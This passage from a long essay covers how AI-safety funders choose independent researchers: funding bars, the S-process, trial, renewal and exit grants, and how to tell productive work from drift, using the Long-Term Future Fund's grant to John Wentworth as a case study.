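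One highly recommended applicant with a doctorate in theoretical computer science lived somewhere cheap and wanted $55,000 for a year of independent research on how very capable AI systems fail. The fund would have supported this application even with only $100,000 to spend in six months. Another applicant had a doctorate in machine learning and wanted $120,000 for a year to develop a new approach to interpretability. The fund would have supported that one only if it had about $1 million. Both applicants had relevant doctorates, so the price probably explains much of the difference, as the second grant would have cost more than twice as much as the first. The strong recommendation must have helped too.

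A third applicant, with a doctorate in computer science, asked for $85,000 to spend a year on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act. The fund would have made this grant only if it had about $7.5 million, at which point its bar would have returned to 2.0. It had already paid this person to learn about machine-learning safety, without substantial results, so the fund manager had evidence about the applicant's funded work that she wouldn't have for a stranger. The new subject was different enough that the earlier failure didn't settle the matter, but that difference also made the earlier training less useful.

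A low cost wasn't enough to justify a grant. One doctoral student asked for $2,000 to present an alignment paper at a prestigious conference. The fund managers didn't think the research was particularly impactful, and presenting work of little value to a larger audience does little good. They would have funded the request only with a budget of $10 million for six months, which was more than the fund ever had for a period that long.

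Zhang also described a common kind of borderline applicant, a recent graduate of a leading university who wants six to twelve months' pay. A well-known mentor likes the project, but the fund managers don't. The applicant shows some interest and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. He thought the typical application of this kind was slightly below 2.5, so the fund would have approved it in early 2022 and rejected it a year later. More signs of dedication or talent would raise his opinion, and signs of dishonesty would lower it.

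The 2024 cases are harder to interpret because the fund didn't say which of them it had approved. The most expensive was $175,000 for three years of doctoral research on predicting AI systems' behaviour. On the illustrative figures used earlier, it would cost $583,000 per extra researcher-year. Even if the applicant had a 30% chance of success, it would cost $292,000. The applicant's strong publication record and the research the fund could expect during the three years presumably kept it near the bar.

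A reader asked whether applicants near the bar would have succeeded if they had asked for 10% to 25% less. A 25% cut makes the same work a third more cost-effective, which could easily lift a close application over the bar. It would not be enough for an application far below the bar, and a stipend that runs out before the work is finished can be worse value than a full one. A sensible fund manager would offer the smaller amount herself and ask what the applicant would leave out. An earlier list, from November 2023, included only promising applications that the Long-Term Future Fund had turned down for lack of money, so some of those applicants might well have accepted such an offer.

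### The S-process

Unlike the methods above, the S-process doesn't require a group to agree on one list. It began at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where Zvi Mowshowitz has evaluated applications in four rounds. He explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) that once everyone has stated how much they value further money to each project, they take turns giving to their best remaining option. In Lightcone Commons, each evaluator writes a funding order, which sets out how they would spend the money if they were the only funder. Funders can rank projects in the same way, or rank the evaluators they trust.

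In this invented example, Ines and Omar are evaluators. Petra has $200,000 to give away and follows Ines's evaluations, while Quentin has $100,000 and follows Omar's. Three projects need funding: $36,000 for Lena's six-month stipend, $150,000 for a small laboratory, and $120,000 for a training course.

Ines has read Lena's revised plan and thinks very highly of it, so she puts Lena first. She would then give the laboratory its first $120,000, then fund the course in full. Omar has never heard of Lena and leaves her out. He would fund the laboratory's full request, then the course.

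The algorithm starts at the top of each order. Only Ines wants to fund Lena, so Petra pays the full $36,000. Both evaluators want to fund the laboratory's first $120,000, so Petra and Quentin split it in proportion to their budgets. She pays $80,000 and he pays $40,000. Only Omar thinks the laboratory's last $30,000 is worth funding, so Quentin pays it. Quentin gives his remaining $30,000 to the course. Petra gives it $60,000, keeping the same two-to-one ratio, and then adds her remaining $24,000.

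| | Petra pays | Quentin pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena's stipend | $36,000 | $0 | $36,000 |
| Laboratory | $80,000 | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Course | $84,000 | $30,000 | $114,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

Petra and Quentin can look at this result before they commit. If one of them changes a budget or an order, the other can respond, and the round ends only when everyone approves. They then have two months to pay. A funder who doesn't pay can never take part again.

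Lena does much better here than she might under averaged votes. Suppose five evaluators had scored her from −5 to +5, with Ines giving +5 and four strangers each giving a cautious +1. Her average would be 1.8, below every bar that the Long-Term Future Fund reported. Under the S-process, the strangers' lack of knowledge about her doesn't count against her. But her funding now depends entirely on Petra's trust in Ines, so she gets nothing if Petra leaves the round. If Quentin leaves instead, Lena still gets her stipend, while the laboratory receives $120,000 and the course $44,000.

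The S-process can also reward dishonesty. Ines might leave the laboratory off her list, hoping that Omar's funder will pay for it and leave Petra more for the course. Quentin would then spend his entire $100,000 on the laboratory, which would still be $50,000 short, while Petra would fund Lena and the course in full and have $44,000 left. Mowshowitz thinks such tricks are possible but obvious to everyone else, and that evaluators who try them defeat their own purpose. That seems plausible for a small group who know one another, but it would be harder to rely on if the platform attracted hundreds of funders with their own evaluators.

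Getting someone like Ines to read the application at all may be harder. Evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's last round had over 200 applications and were supposed to spend about 30 hours on them, or nine minutes each. Mowshowitz often spent far longer and still felt short of time. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field, which gives them more time for the rest. Its staff read every application first and attach star ratings, subject tags, and a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text. An evaluator in a hurry may well start with the highest-rated applications, so a low staff rating could keep an unusual applicant from finding an advocate.

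No one on the platform can veto a grant that another funder wants to make. This helps unfashionable research get funded, but it also makes it easier to fund projects that could do damage. If fifteen evaluators each have a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one of them will recommend it. Averaging their ratings would almost certainly stop it. A fund could reasonably let a single enthusiast approve a stipend whose worst likely outcome is wasted money, and require wider agreement whenever anyone sees a serious risk of harm.

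Lightcone Commons has published a report on its first round. A reader should look at the number of grants to individuals as well as the dollar amounts to judge from such reports how well the process serves people like Lena, since one $2 million grant to an organisation is as much money as fifty stipends of $40,000. The share going to individuals is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of applications came from them.

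### The funding bar as more money arrives

A fund with more money can support more of the applications it receives, so it should lower its bar. It is difficult to decide how far to lower the bar in anticipation of money that hasn't arrived. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. If the company's pledge means 5% of all its shares, it is worth about $75 billion at that valuation.

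Nobody knows how much of this will go to alignment research, or when. But a thousandth of $75 billion would be about eight times the roughly $9.1 million that the Long-Term Future Fund granted in the year to March 2023. Earlier in 2026, when Anthropic was worth $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the co-founders' pledges alone came to $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away.

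The article also reports an argument by Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, that his own dollars are worth more now if a lot of money will reach the charities he cares about next year. The same applies to a fund. Suppose it currently pays up to $200,000 for an extra researcher-year, but expects money to be so plentiful next year that it will pay up to $300,000. A dollar it keeps until then will buy research at the higher price, so it should make any grant today that costs less than $300,000 per researcher-year, including many it would previously have rejected.

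Good projects also seem to be waiting for money. Mowshowitz says he would have been happy to see his choices in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round receive vastly more than the round had available. A researcher who starts training now might also be ready to lead a team by the time the new donors want to fund one.

The money may never come, which is one argument against lowering the bar that far. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported that Claude estimated 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that existing donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI, so existing and new funding could disappear together.

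To add this risk to the example, suppose there is a 10% chance of a crash, after which money is so scarce that even grants costing $100,000 per researcher-year go unfunded. On average, a dollar kept until next year would buy as much research as a dollar spent today at $250,000 per researcher-year. So the fund should still lower its bar, but only about half as far. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that funding might be worth much less after a crash, perhaps because AI would be advancing more slowly. If so, the fund has less reason to save money for one.

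More money also doesn't create more people who can judge applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already had a "huge torrent of applications", as Mowshowitz puts it, and no more time to read them. A fund that lowers its bar will have more applications close to the bar, and those take the longest to decide. Mowshowitz also expects most new donors, left to themselves, to choose safe, easily understood projects and miss the small and strange ones. In that case, the bar for established organisations could fall a long way while money for individuals stays almost as scarce as before. A small fund would then do better to look for people the large donors overlook, since others will soon fund the obvious candidates.

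The Long-Term Future Fund spread donations over months but generally didn't save them for later years, partly because its managers didn't consider themselves experts on when to spend and couldn't invest the money aggressively. If it received more than it expected, it would lower its bar and look harder for applicants. If it had $10 million to spend over six months, it thought it might start its own projects or reconsider its policy against saving, instead of funding everything the money could cover. It would not fund a project it expected to do more harm than good, however much money it had.

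Looking for better applicants before lowering the bar seems right, because a lower bar is hard on grantees if the fund has to raise it again. When the Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, it calculated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Some of those grantees may have left jobs for alignment research, then found a year later that work of the same quality was no longer good enough. A fund that lowers its bar in 2027 should tell new grantees how close they were to it and warn them that it may be higher when they next apply.

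## Setting the length: trial grants, renewals and exit grants

A fund manager who wants to support an applicant must decide how many months to pay for. Many applicants ask for a year, which is long enough to finish a project and gives them some financial security. The fund can instead offer a trial grant of three or four months and decide about the remaining months after seeing some work.

The main reason to start small is that nobody knows yet whether the applicant can work alone. Her papers and references come from work she did with a supervisor or an employer, so they can't show whether, on her own, she will pick a sensible problem or admit after five weeks that it isn't working. In the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 question session, Asya Bergal told a physicist that paying a smart person to find out whether AI safety suits them was a really good use of money. If the person turned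 out to be good, Bergal had "in some sense paid for a whole lifetime" of good research. A fund manager in Zhang's 2023 session likewise thought that most of the expected benefit of borderline alignment grants came from the chance that the researcher would prove surprisingly good, and much less from the first project.

Employers could learn this by hiring people on probation, but Adam Gleave pointed out that probation takes up a lot of supervisors' time and that firing people tends to harm morale. Funders don't have to fire anyone, because a grant ends on its own.

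### Why few researchers got a second grant

A questioner in the 2020 session had noticed that few individuals seemed to receive a second or third grant, and worried that people would try independent research once, run out of money, and go back to "safe" things like academia.

Gleave, answering for the Long-Term Future Fund, said the fund was happy to renew a grant if the researcher was making strong progress and independent work was still the best option for them. He gave two examples from that round, Joe Collman and Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI risk. But many grants paid for a career change or a one-off project, so he expected most not to be renewed. He said the bar for renewals also tended to be higher, because the fund would take a chance on a project that would probably fail but wouldn't renew the grant once the project had clearly failed.

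A low renewal rate therefore doesn't show that the fund abandoned people. If someone on an upskilling grant finds a job after six months, the grant has succeeded without a renewal. Gleave didn't say how many grants ended this way, so the questioner couldn't tell whether the worry was justified.

The fund's managers also disagreed about what independent research was for. Gleave wanted a compelling case that no organisation would be a good home for the applicant, so on his view each further grant needs a stronger justification than the last. Some colleagues worried more about bad incentives inside universities and other established organisations, and on their view a few good years should make the next grant easier to get.

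The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report contains both attitudes. Daniel Eth recommended a third grant, of $80,401, to Tegan McCaslin, who was comparing the evolution of animal brains with progress in AI. His main reason was what she had produced with the first two grants, though he had some doubt that working independently was best for her. Evan Hubinger, who recommended $35,000 for John Wentworth, wrote that researchers who have shown they can do good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they feel comfortable pursuing ideas that excite nobody else.

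Renewals for proven researchers can be quick. When Oliver Habryka recommended a third $30,000 grant to Alexander Turner, he didn't investigate much further, because he had examined the previous two closely and this one seemed very similar.

Gleave expected the need for individual grants to shrink. He guessed that most organisations could grow by 10% to 30% a year while still mentoring new staff properly, and that this growth would overtake the supply of new people in three to seven years. Nearly six years later, EA Funds still said the field lacked organisations. Someone who takes a first grant to support themselves until they find a job may therefore need funding for much longer than the fund expected.

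### What a trial saves

In this illustrative example, 100 applicants look equally good to the fund, but only 20 would be productive if funded. If the fund gives each applicant a one-year grant of $60,000, it spends $6 million and gets 20 productive years, or $300,000 per productive year.

Suppose it instead gives everyone a four-month trial grant of $20,000 each, for a total of $2 million. The 20 productive people each work for a third of a year, giving 6.7 productive years. Each of those years also costs $300,000, so the trial has saved nothing yet.

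The fund saves money by choosing whom to renew. If its review passes 80% of the productive people and 20% of the rest, it renews 16 people from each group, at $40,000 per person for the remaining eight months. These 32 renewals cost $1.28 million and add 10.7 productive years. In total, the fund spends $3.28 million on 17.3 productive years, or about $189,000 per productive year.

The table shows how much this depends on the accuracy of the review. In the last column, each productive researcher loses two weeks of the trial to reapplying. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund thought an application should take one to four hours, but a grantee also has to write up unfinished results, ask for references and look for other work in case the application is rejected.

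| | Renewals | Total cost | Productive years | Cost per productive year | With two weeks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year grants | none | $6.00m | 20.0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Trial passes 80% of the productive, 20% of the rest | 32 | $3.28m | 17.3 | $189,000 | $198,000 |
| Trial passes 60% and 40% | 44 | $3.76m | 14.7 | $256,000 | $271,000 |
| Trial tells the fund nothing, passes half of each | 50 | $4.00m | 13.3 | $300,000 | $318,000 |

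With the 60% and 40% review, trials stop being cheaper once reapplying takes each productive researcher about five and a half weeks. With the better review, trials would still be cheaper even if reapplying took her almost all of the four months. To improve its trials, a fund should therefore work on the quality of its review before shortening its forms. At three hours each, a hundred reviews would take up about a tenth of the Long-Term Future Fund's working year.

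The example also shows why the bar is higher for renewals. Under the better review, 68 people fail, and only four of them would have been productive. Renewing all 68 would cost about $1 million per productive year. The fund could justify their first grants because it was also paying for information, which it now has.

A trial is a waste if the fund can't afford the renewals. In the example, the fund needs 64 cents for renewals for every dollar it spends on trials. A fund with $1 million could run about 30 trials and keep nearly $400,000 for renewals. If it ran 50 trials, it would find about eight people worth renewing but have no money left for them. Raising the bar during a trial creates the same problem, because a researcher can do exactly what she promised and still fall short of the new standard for renewal.

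These figures are based on valuing all productive researchers equally, which a hits-based fund would not do. Suppose one of the 20 productive researchers is exceptional. For the price of 100 one-year grants, the fund could put about 183 people through trials and renewals, including 1.8 exceptional people on average. It would keep more exceptional people than it would with one-year grants if each had at least a 55% chance of passing the review. That may be optimistic for someone whose idea looks strange after four months. The fund would also need 83 more applicants of the same quality, and it may not have them.

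### The case against short grants

A fund may have to judge a four-month trial grant on only eight or nine weeks of work, some of which the grantee spent reading and setting up her computer. The average response time at the Long-Term Future Fund was close to two months, so a grantee who couldn't afford a gap in her income would have had to reapply about halfway through the trial.

A sensible grantee will notice this and choose a project that produces results by week eight. She may extend a published experiment that she privately thinks is unimportant, and drop a question that might have established her career. A fund could lose work like McCaslin's this way. Eth thought her questions were very ambitious, in a good way, and unlikely to get much attention from academics. After two grants she had finished one report and drafted another, but a reviewer in her fourth month might well have seen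 neither.

Financial insecurity probably also makes researchers' work worse. Gleave included having enough savings to avoid it in his list of things that make researchers more productive. Paying people four months at a time makes that security harder to achieve, so it is an odd choice for a fund that values it.

A trial grant can look like a bad financial deal to anyone with a decent job. In 2023 a fund manager described the Long-Term Future Fund's normal policy as paying 70% of what the grantee would otherwise earn. On those terms, someone who leaves a $100,000 salary gets about $23,000 for a four-month trial. If the fund then declines to renew the grant and she needs two months to find another job, she will have earned about $23,000 in six months instead of $50,000.

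Independent researchers also have to do their own paperwork. One grantee, who had lived on scholarships and fellowships for nearly ten years, consulted a tax lawyer in Brazil and learned that the grant was tax-exempt there. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism had said that many grantees did pay tax. A less experienced grantee might have paid tax on a small grant unnecessarily. Gavin Taylor, a board member of the virtual research institute IGDORE, suggested that such institutes could act as formal employers, which may help researchers get healthcare or welfare benefits. Steven Byrnes calculated that this would leave him with less money for his own project in the United States, though he warned that he might have made a mistake.

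People with good alternatives are the most likely to refuse a short trial grant. If four of the 20 productive applicants in the example turn down a four-month trial, and none of the others do, the cost per productive year rises from $189,000 to $222,000. With the weaker review it rises from $256,000 to $305,000, which is worse than giving everyone a year. The fund would probably never find out that the grant's length was the problem, because people who stay in their jobs don't usually explain why they refused.

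A long grant with no review can also harm the researcher. A manager in the 2023 session said he preferred junior applicants with good mentors partly because they were less likely to become directionless or depressed. A year alone on the wrong problem can be worse for a researcher than an early refusal, if she can still pay the rent after being refused.

### Exit grants

An exit grant is a last, limited payment that gives a researcher time to find a job or another funder. It differs from bridge funding because the researcher has no definite job or funding lined up. The fund expects no research in return.

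Nobody in the 2020 session described a regular exit grant, but Bergal suggested something close: a safety net that would let people who generally do good work start projects and wind them down without fearing for their livelihood. She also thought it could create "some pretty bad incentives". A grantee given an exit grant might spend it continuing a project that the fund has just rejected, or treat it as the first step in negotiating a renewal. Donors may also dislike paying somebody to stop working on a project.

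A fund can deal with most of this by fixing the terms before the trial begins. Everyone who completes a trial honestly and isn't renewed should get the same exit grant of a set number of weeks' pay, given only once. Spending those weeks on the rejected project would be unwise, but it wouldn't cost the fund anything extra.

In the example, a month's exit pay of $5,000 for each of the 68 people who fail the better review would cost $340,000. This would raise the cost per productive year from $189,000 to about $209,000, which is less than the $222,000 it would reach if four good applicants refused the trial. With the weaker review, the cost per productive year would be $275,000 with exit grants, compared with $305,000 if the four refused. Exit grants therefore save the fund money if a month's pay is enough to persuade those four people to accept the trial. No fund seems to have tested whether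 it is, and two months' pay may be more realistic for someone with children.

Exit grants are also useful when a fund closes. A researcher on a trial grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 could have done excellent work and still had nobody to renew her grant after the fund closed. She would have had to apply to funders who didn't know her, hadn't seen her improve, and had no reason to feel responsible for the original decision to fund her.

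### A renewal procedure

The simplest way to make a trial less frightening is to approve the whole period and pay in instalments. Josh Jacobson asked for $106,000 to spend a year researching practical ways to improve people's productivity and safety. A committee that included Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, thought this was a lot for a project that might not work. It offered $53,000 straight away and the same amount after six months if his progress report was satisfactory. The Long-Term Future Fund, which was paying half, said it earmarked $26,500 for its share of the second instalment.

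Jacobson therefore didn't have to compete with new applicants for the second half, and he wouldn't have been affected if the fund had raised its standards. The fund had to hold money for six months that could have gone to somebody else. That seems fair, since it was the fund that wanted to wait.

The same arrangement would suit Lena, the fictional software engineer, who asked for $36,000 for six months. The fund could pay her $18,000 for the first three months. She would agree to finish at least three short projects, send each write-up to a working researcher who had promised to criticise it, and say which project she would continue and why. These criteria don't require any experiment to succeed, so she has less reason to choose experiments that are likely to work.

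Lena would send in her work at the end of week eight, and the fund would answer by the end of week ten, three weeks before her money ran out. If the fund said yes, it would release the other $18,000. If it said no, it would pay her $9,000 for a further six weeks, bringing the total cost to $27,000. If the fund missed its deadline, it should extend her stipend until it answered, and having to pay for delays would probably make them less frequent.

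Funds have been reluctant to write down such criteria. A commenter in the 2020 session asked whether managers recorded in advance what they would want to see before renewing a grant. One manager replied that they had written informal notes about what would convince them a grant had been a good idea, but had no formal process. Habryka doubted that formal forecasts were practical. He said that getting five rather disagreeable people to agree on exactly what they were predicting took a long time, and that a useful set of forecasts for his own work on LessWrong usually took him at least five to ten hours.

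Renewal criteria should be much easier to set, because only the fund manager and the grantee have to agree on them. Habryka himself set one in a single sentence when he recommended David Manheim's grant in 2019, writing that he would be fairly hesitant to recommend another if Manheim suddenly stopped taking part in public discussion. Manheim knew what he had to keep doing, and Habryka recommended a second grant in 2021.

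A participant in the session suggested a check that takes even less effort. The fund could predict whether, after 12 months, a trusted outsider who already knew the project would rate their excitement about the grant at least 7 out of 10. This would be a good test of the fund's judgement but a poor criterion for the grantee, who has little control over how easily the outsider gets excited.

### When to start with a longer grant

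Sometimes an applicant's dates determine how long the grant should be. Toby Bonvoisin asked for seven months' funding because his offer of a doctorate at Oxford had come too late for other sources to cover that period. A four-month trial grant would have left three of those months unfunded. In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published fictionalised applications near its funding bar, and their lengths ranged from four months to finish a book to three years of a doctorate.

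Trials are also pointless when the fund already knows what it would learn. If 90 of the 100 applicants in the example would be productive, one-year grants cost about $66,700 per productive year. Trials with the better review would lower that to about $63,600, but losing two weeks to reapplying would use up almost all of that saving. For someone like Wentworth, whose earlier work had convinced several experts, the fund should offer at least a year and probably two. Habryka went much further in 2020. Asked what he would do with $1 billion, he guessed that he would give at least $10 million each to the 20 people doing the best work on the long-term future, though he asked readers not to hold him to it.

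A longer grant may be necessary when other people need to see a commitment before they will do their part. Amon Elders received $250,000 for a doctorate in AI safety. Gleave wrote that having funding was important to securing an offer, because Britain had little money for foreign doctoral students after Brexit. Elders received five offers. Four months' pay with a promise to consider renewal would not have reassured any university. Nor would it reassure a researcher who has to move her family to another country or give up a post that she can't get back.

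Slow work needs a longer first grant too, but the fund has more reason to hesitate here, because an unproductive researcher would also say "it will take years". A mentor can make the grant less risky. Adam Shimi, whose year of research Gleave supported, talked to his mentor every week, so somebody would notice if he got lost. Shimi was also finding it hard to get a job at an organisation during the pandemic, and the year gave him time to look. If a researcher has no mentor, the fund could still grant a year and arrange for a specialist to talk to them after four months, with no money depending on the conversation.

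A year of funding can serve as a trial. In 2021 Bergal supported a grant to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose new staff included Linch Zhang. She hadn't seen any major written work by him, but he had a good forecasting record, and she was willing to pay for a year of his time to see what he produced. He later became a manager of the fund.

Starting with a longer grant is less risky than it looks, because researchers don't always use all the money. When someone in Zhang's session asked whether grantees could return funds, for example if they found a job while still learning the skills, a fund manager said they could and sometimes did. A fund could encourage this by stating in the grant agreement that grantees can return unused money, and by letting those who leave early keep an extra month's pay. If Lena had a year's grant at $6,000 a month and found a job after five months,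 she would keep $6,000 of the remaining $42,000 and return $36,000.

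## Telling productive work from drift

After a fund pays out a year's grant, it may hear nothing from the researcher until she reapplies. She may be making slow progress on a hard problem, or she may be drifting, which means continuing with work that produces nothing others can use, without changing course when it fails. A drifting researcher may still be busy, writing code all day and filling several notebooks, and she may be the last person to notice that anything is wrong.

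### Why they look alike for months

Imagine that Lena, the software engineer, has spent three months testing whether a probe can detect when a language model misleads its user. The probe did no better than guessing, and she now wants to study how models represent what their users believe. Perhaps she learned from the failure that a model can't mislead people without representing their beliefs in some way, which would make the new question better than the old one. Or perhaps she is avoiding the next step, which was to label 2,000 transcripts by hand. She would have worked the same hours in either case, and could send the fund the same positive email.

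It is hard to tell from a lack of results whether a researcher is drifting. Nobody knows how long it should take to find a good definition of deception, for example, and experiments that find nothing are a normal part of research. Neel Nanda warned that first projects rarely have much impact, so a fund that treated every beginner without results as drifting would give up on nearly all of them.

Experienced people get stuck too. In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, Oliver Habryka explained an $80,000 grant to Logan Strohl, who was developing a method for investigating questions in fields with no settled theory. In Habryka's experience, people thinking about alignment often struggled with almost any open problem, because the problems seemed "far too big and ill-defined". If he was right, being stuck is weak evidence about a particular researcher.

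### What an evaluator can observe

A fund manager can compare the question a researcher asked in January with the one she asks in April. "How do models deceive people?" might have become "Does the probe fail on long tasks because its training examples were all one sentence long?", which an experiment could answer. But a researcher can also make a question more precise by narrowing it until nobody cares about the answer. Some good research also becomes vaguer for a while, because the researcher has found that her precise question rested on a confusion. The fund manager should therefore ask what the researcher would do differently depending on the answer.

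She can also look for failed ideas that the researcher wrote up and dropped. A page on why the probe failed could save somebody else three months, and it shows that Lena has stopped working on it. This sign is misleading when people drop ideas too early, as the AI agents did in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. Someone who writes six thoughtful reports on failed projects in a year may be leaving each one just as it gets difficult.

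Use and criticism by other people are better evidence, because a researcher can't produce them alone. Even a hostile critic who spends a week on a theorem has judged it worth the time. But attention depends on connections as well as quality. Daniel Eth thought that Tegan McCaslin's reports on brains and AI had received less attention than they deserved, and that many people who would value them didn't know they existed. He noted that independent work is less likely to come from inside a network that will naturally share it. Conversely, a well-connected researcher can get more attention than her work deserves if her friends cite whatever she writes.

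Finally, the fund manager can ask the researcher what she has changed her mind about in the past three months, and why. A good answer includes a specific event, such as finding a counterexample or hearing an objection from a named person. Articulate people can invent such a story afterwards, so it helps to check the answer against dated notes. Shy people may have had excellent reasons for changing their minds but explain them badly.

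### Empirical and conceptual work

In empirical work, a few weeks should usually produce something another person could inspect, even if only a graph showing no effect. Lena can write down what she expects before each experiment, and a stranger can rerun her code. If she has spent four months improving her tools without using them to answer a research question, the fund manager should worry.

Conceptual work may produce nothing concrete for a long time. A better sign of progress is that the researcher tests her definitions on awkward cases and reports where they fail. Another is that a second person can apply a definition to a new case and reach the same answer as the researcher. If she answers every objection with a new term that only she can use correctly, the theory may be growing without improving.

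Silence is therefore stronger evidence of drift in empirical work than in conceptual work. Suppose that in both kinds of work, 30% of a fund's grantees are drifting, and 60% of those have published nothing for three months. If only 15% of productive empirical researchers go silent for that long, there is a 63% chance that a silent one is drifting, which justifies a phone call this week. If half of productive conceptual researchers go silent for that long, silence raises the chance of drift only from 30% to 34%.

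### The $35,000 grant to John Wentworth

One grant in the May 2021 report shows how hard these signs are to read, even when the researcher publishes a lot. The Long-Term Future Fund gave John Wentworth $35,000 to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. Four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score, and one didn't score it.

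*The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of his research, uses a gas in a box to illustrate his hypothesis that very different minds learn roughly the same concepts. Each collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time not even a superintelligence could predict individual molecules. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume still help with prediction, so a human, an alien and an AI should all end up describing the gas in those terms. Wentworth hypothesizes that much of the world works this way. If he is right, an AI might already have concepts close to the ones people use when they say what they want.

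Evan Hubinger, who recommended the grant, thought the work could reveal much about how AI models use abstractions. His favourite of Wentworth's posts argued that, because of how they use abstractions, AI systems had a real chance of becoming aligned more or less by default. He didn't expect the new analysis to change his view on that question much. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, also wanted Wentworth to continue. According to the fund's summary, the money would let Wentworth produce more work like his earlier posts. The summary didn't include a deadline for producing a test or specify what result would count as failure.

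Wentworth gave himself six months for the project, then reviewed it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He had planned to simulate a realistic system and see whether a short summary captured everything that mattered to distant parts of it, check whether such summaries matched human concepts, and train AI systems to see whether they learned the summaries. None of these experiments was ready to run, because calculating the summaries by brute force would take an impossible amount of computing. He already had a method for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, and had hoped to extend it to chaotic ones by treating each small region as roughly linear. That failed because nobody can tell from a small region alone what information chaos destroys. He went back to what he called "glacially slow theorizing".

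Wentworth's most exciting result was the Telephone Theorem. It says that as information passes through more and more layers of a system, what is left in the long run is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. Information can be perfectly conserved only in quantities that are exactly equal in two parts of the system. Wentworth found this central condition early on but dropped it as a dead end. Two and a half months later, he reached the same condition from another direction and saw its use. An evaluator who spoke to him between those two points would probably have praised him for dropping it quickly.

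At the end of the review, the researcher felt "very close" to a program that could take in a simulation and list its natural abstractions. This would have reassured a fund manager, with some reason, because the researcher had explained exactly why his method failed, what replaced it, and which parts he still couldn't prove. One reader praised him for following his plan and keeping the community informed, but advised most people to wait for the final report.

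Other people took up the idea too. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence*, a guide to it from December 2021, was written in the MATS training programme under Hubinger's mentorship, so it is weaker evidence of independent interest than it looks.

In 2023, three researchers wrote out full proofs of two theorems that Wentworth had published about a year and a half earlier. They credited him with significant conceptual progress but thought the theorems didn't support several of his main claims. The Telephone Theorem, for example, describes what happens at infinite distance, but the theory was supposed to explain concepts like the speed of a turning gear, which matters to someone a few feet away and to nobody in another galaxy. They also worried that there had been no major experiment, although in April, September and December 2021 Wentworth had sounded optimistic about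 running some soon.

Wentworth accepted much of this. He said he had been "a bit overexcited" when he made one claim, and that the finite case had proved harder than he expected. He had run some simple checks on small image-recognition networks, but he wanted to find the right answers quickly and leave making the work easy to defend until later.

Another critic had once pursued the same idea at MIRI. He questioned Wentworth throughout a delayed journey of about 36 hours and still couldn't work out all the technical claims. He thought Wentworth had good intuitions but "oversold and underwhelming" technical ideas. He also said that when he pointed out an error in a separate argument about markets, Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation.

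At the end of 2023 Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell introduced natural latents, a version of the theory that could handle approximation. They then spent three or four months trying to build an image editor on it. The editor didn't work very well, they learned little from the failure, and Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions to guarantee that one agent can translate its concepts into another's. The guarantee holds only in principle, since the agents would still have to find out which words refer to what. Wentworth and Lorell call the conditions "a first step".

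By the end of 2025 their main focus had moved on. *The Plan* describes natural latents as a major foothold and the search for the next one as "wide open, very exploratory". The theory specifies which information a good summary should contain, but explains much less about how a mind would represent it or what laws would connect the summaries. In the comments, one reader saw little progress given how close Wentworth had said he was. Another comment ranked his writing on alignment philosophy third, behind only Eliezer Yudkowsky and Douglas Hofstadter, but doubted that the mathematics was significantly useful.

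*Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on the subject and lists related theories by other people. Other researchers have compared the internal representations of different neural networks directly. Some find that the representations converge, though one critic replies that this would happen with today's systems anyway because they all learn from human photographs, text and code. Other people may therefore answer the original question without using Wentworth's theorems.

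Wentworth's work wasn't drift as defined here, because he changed course when methods failed, and other people formalised, attacked and built on the results. The $35,000 was probably well spent as support for a productive researcher, but it has delivered much less as payment for tools to test a hypothesis. Nearly five years later, the authors were still looking for the next piece of theory.

Wentworth's record of predicting experiments that didn't happen was probably the most useful warning. In late 2022 he himself wrote that theory running ahead of schedule while practice fell behind could mean that the theory was losing touch with reality, though he wasn't too worried yet. An evaluator who doesn't understand any of the mathematics can still track this by writing down what the researcher expects to finish by the next conversation. One missed forecast means little, but three in a row should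 lead to a discussion of what keeps getting in the way.

### Isolation, missing deadlines and private vocabularies

Eth thought the biggest danger in long-term independent research was that the work would drift away from what the field needs and become nearly worthless. He also worried about the lack of feedback, both on projects and on the researcher's skills. If Lena worked in an organisation, a colleague who needed her result by Thursday would notice if it didn't come. Working alone, she has to set her own deadlines, as Wentworth did with his six months, and nobody minds if she moves them.

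Isolation also affects how people write. Habryka observed that researchers often publish clumsy formulations of their ideas that other people then have to work with, and that this builds up into "research debt". He admired Alexander Turner for putting so much effort into explaining his work. A researcher with no colleagues can use private terms for months without having to define them, and by then the few people able to check her work may not want to learn them.

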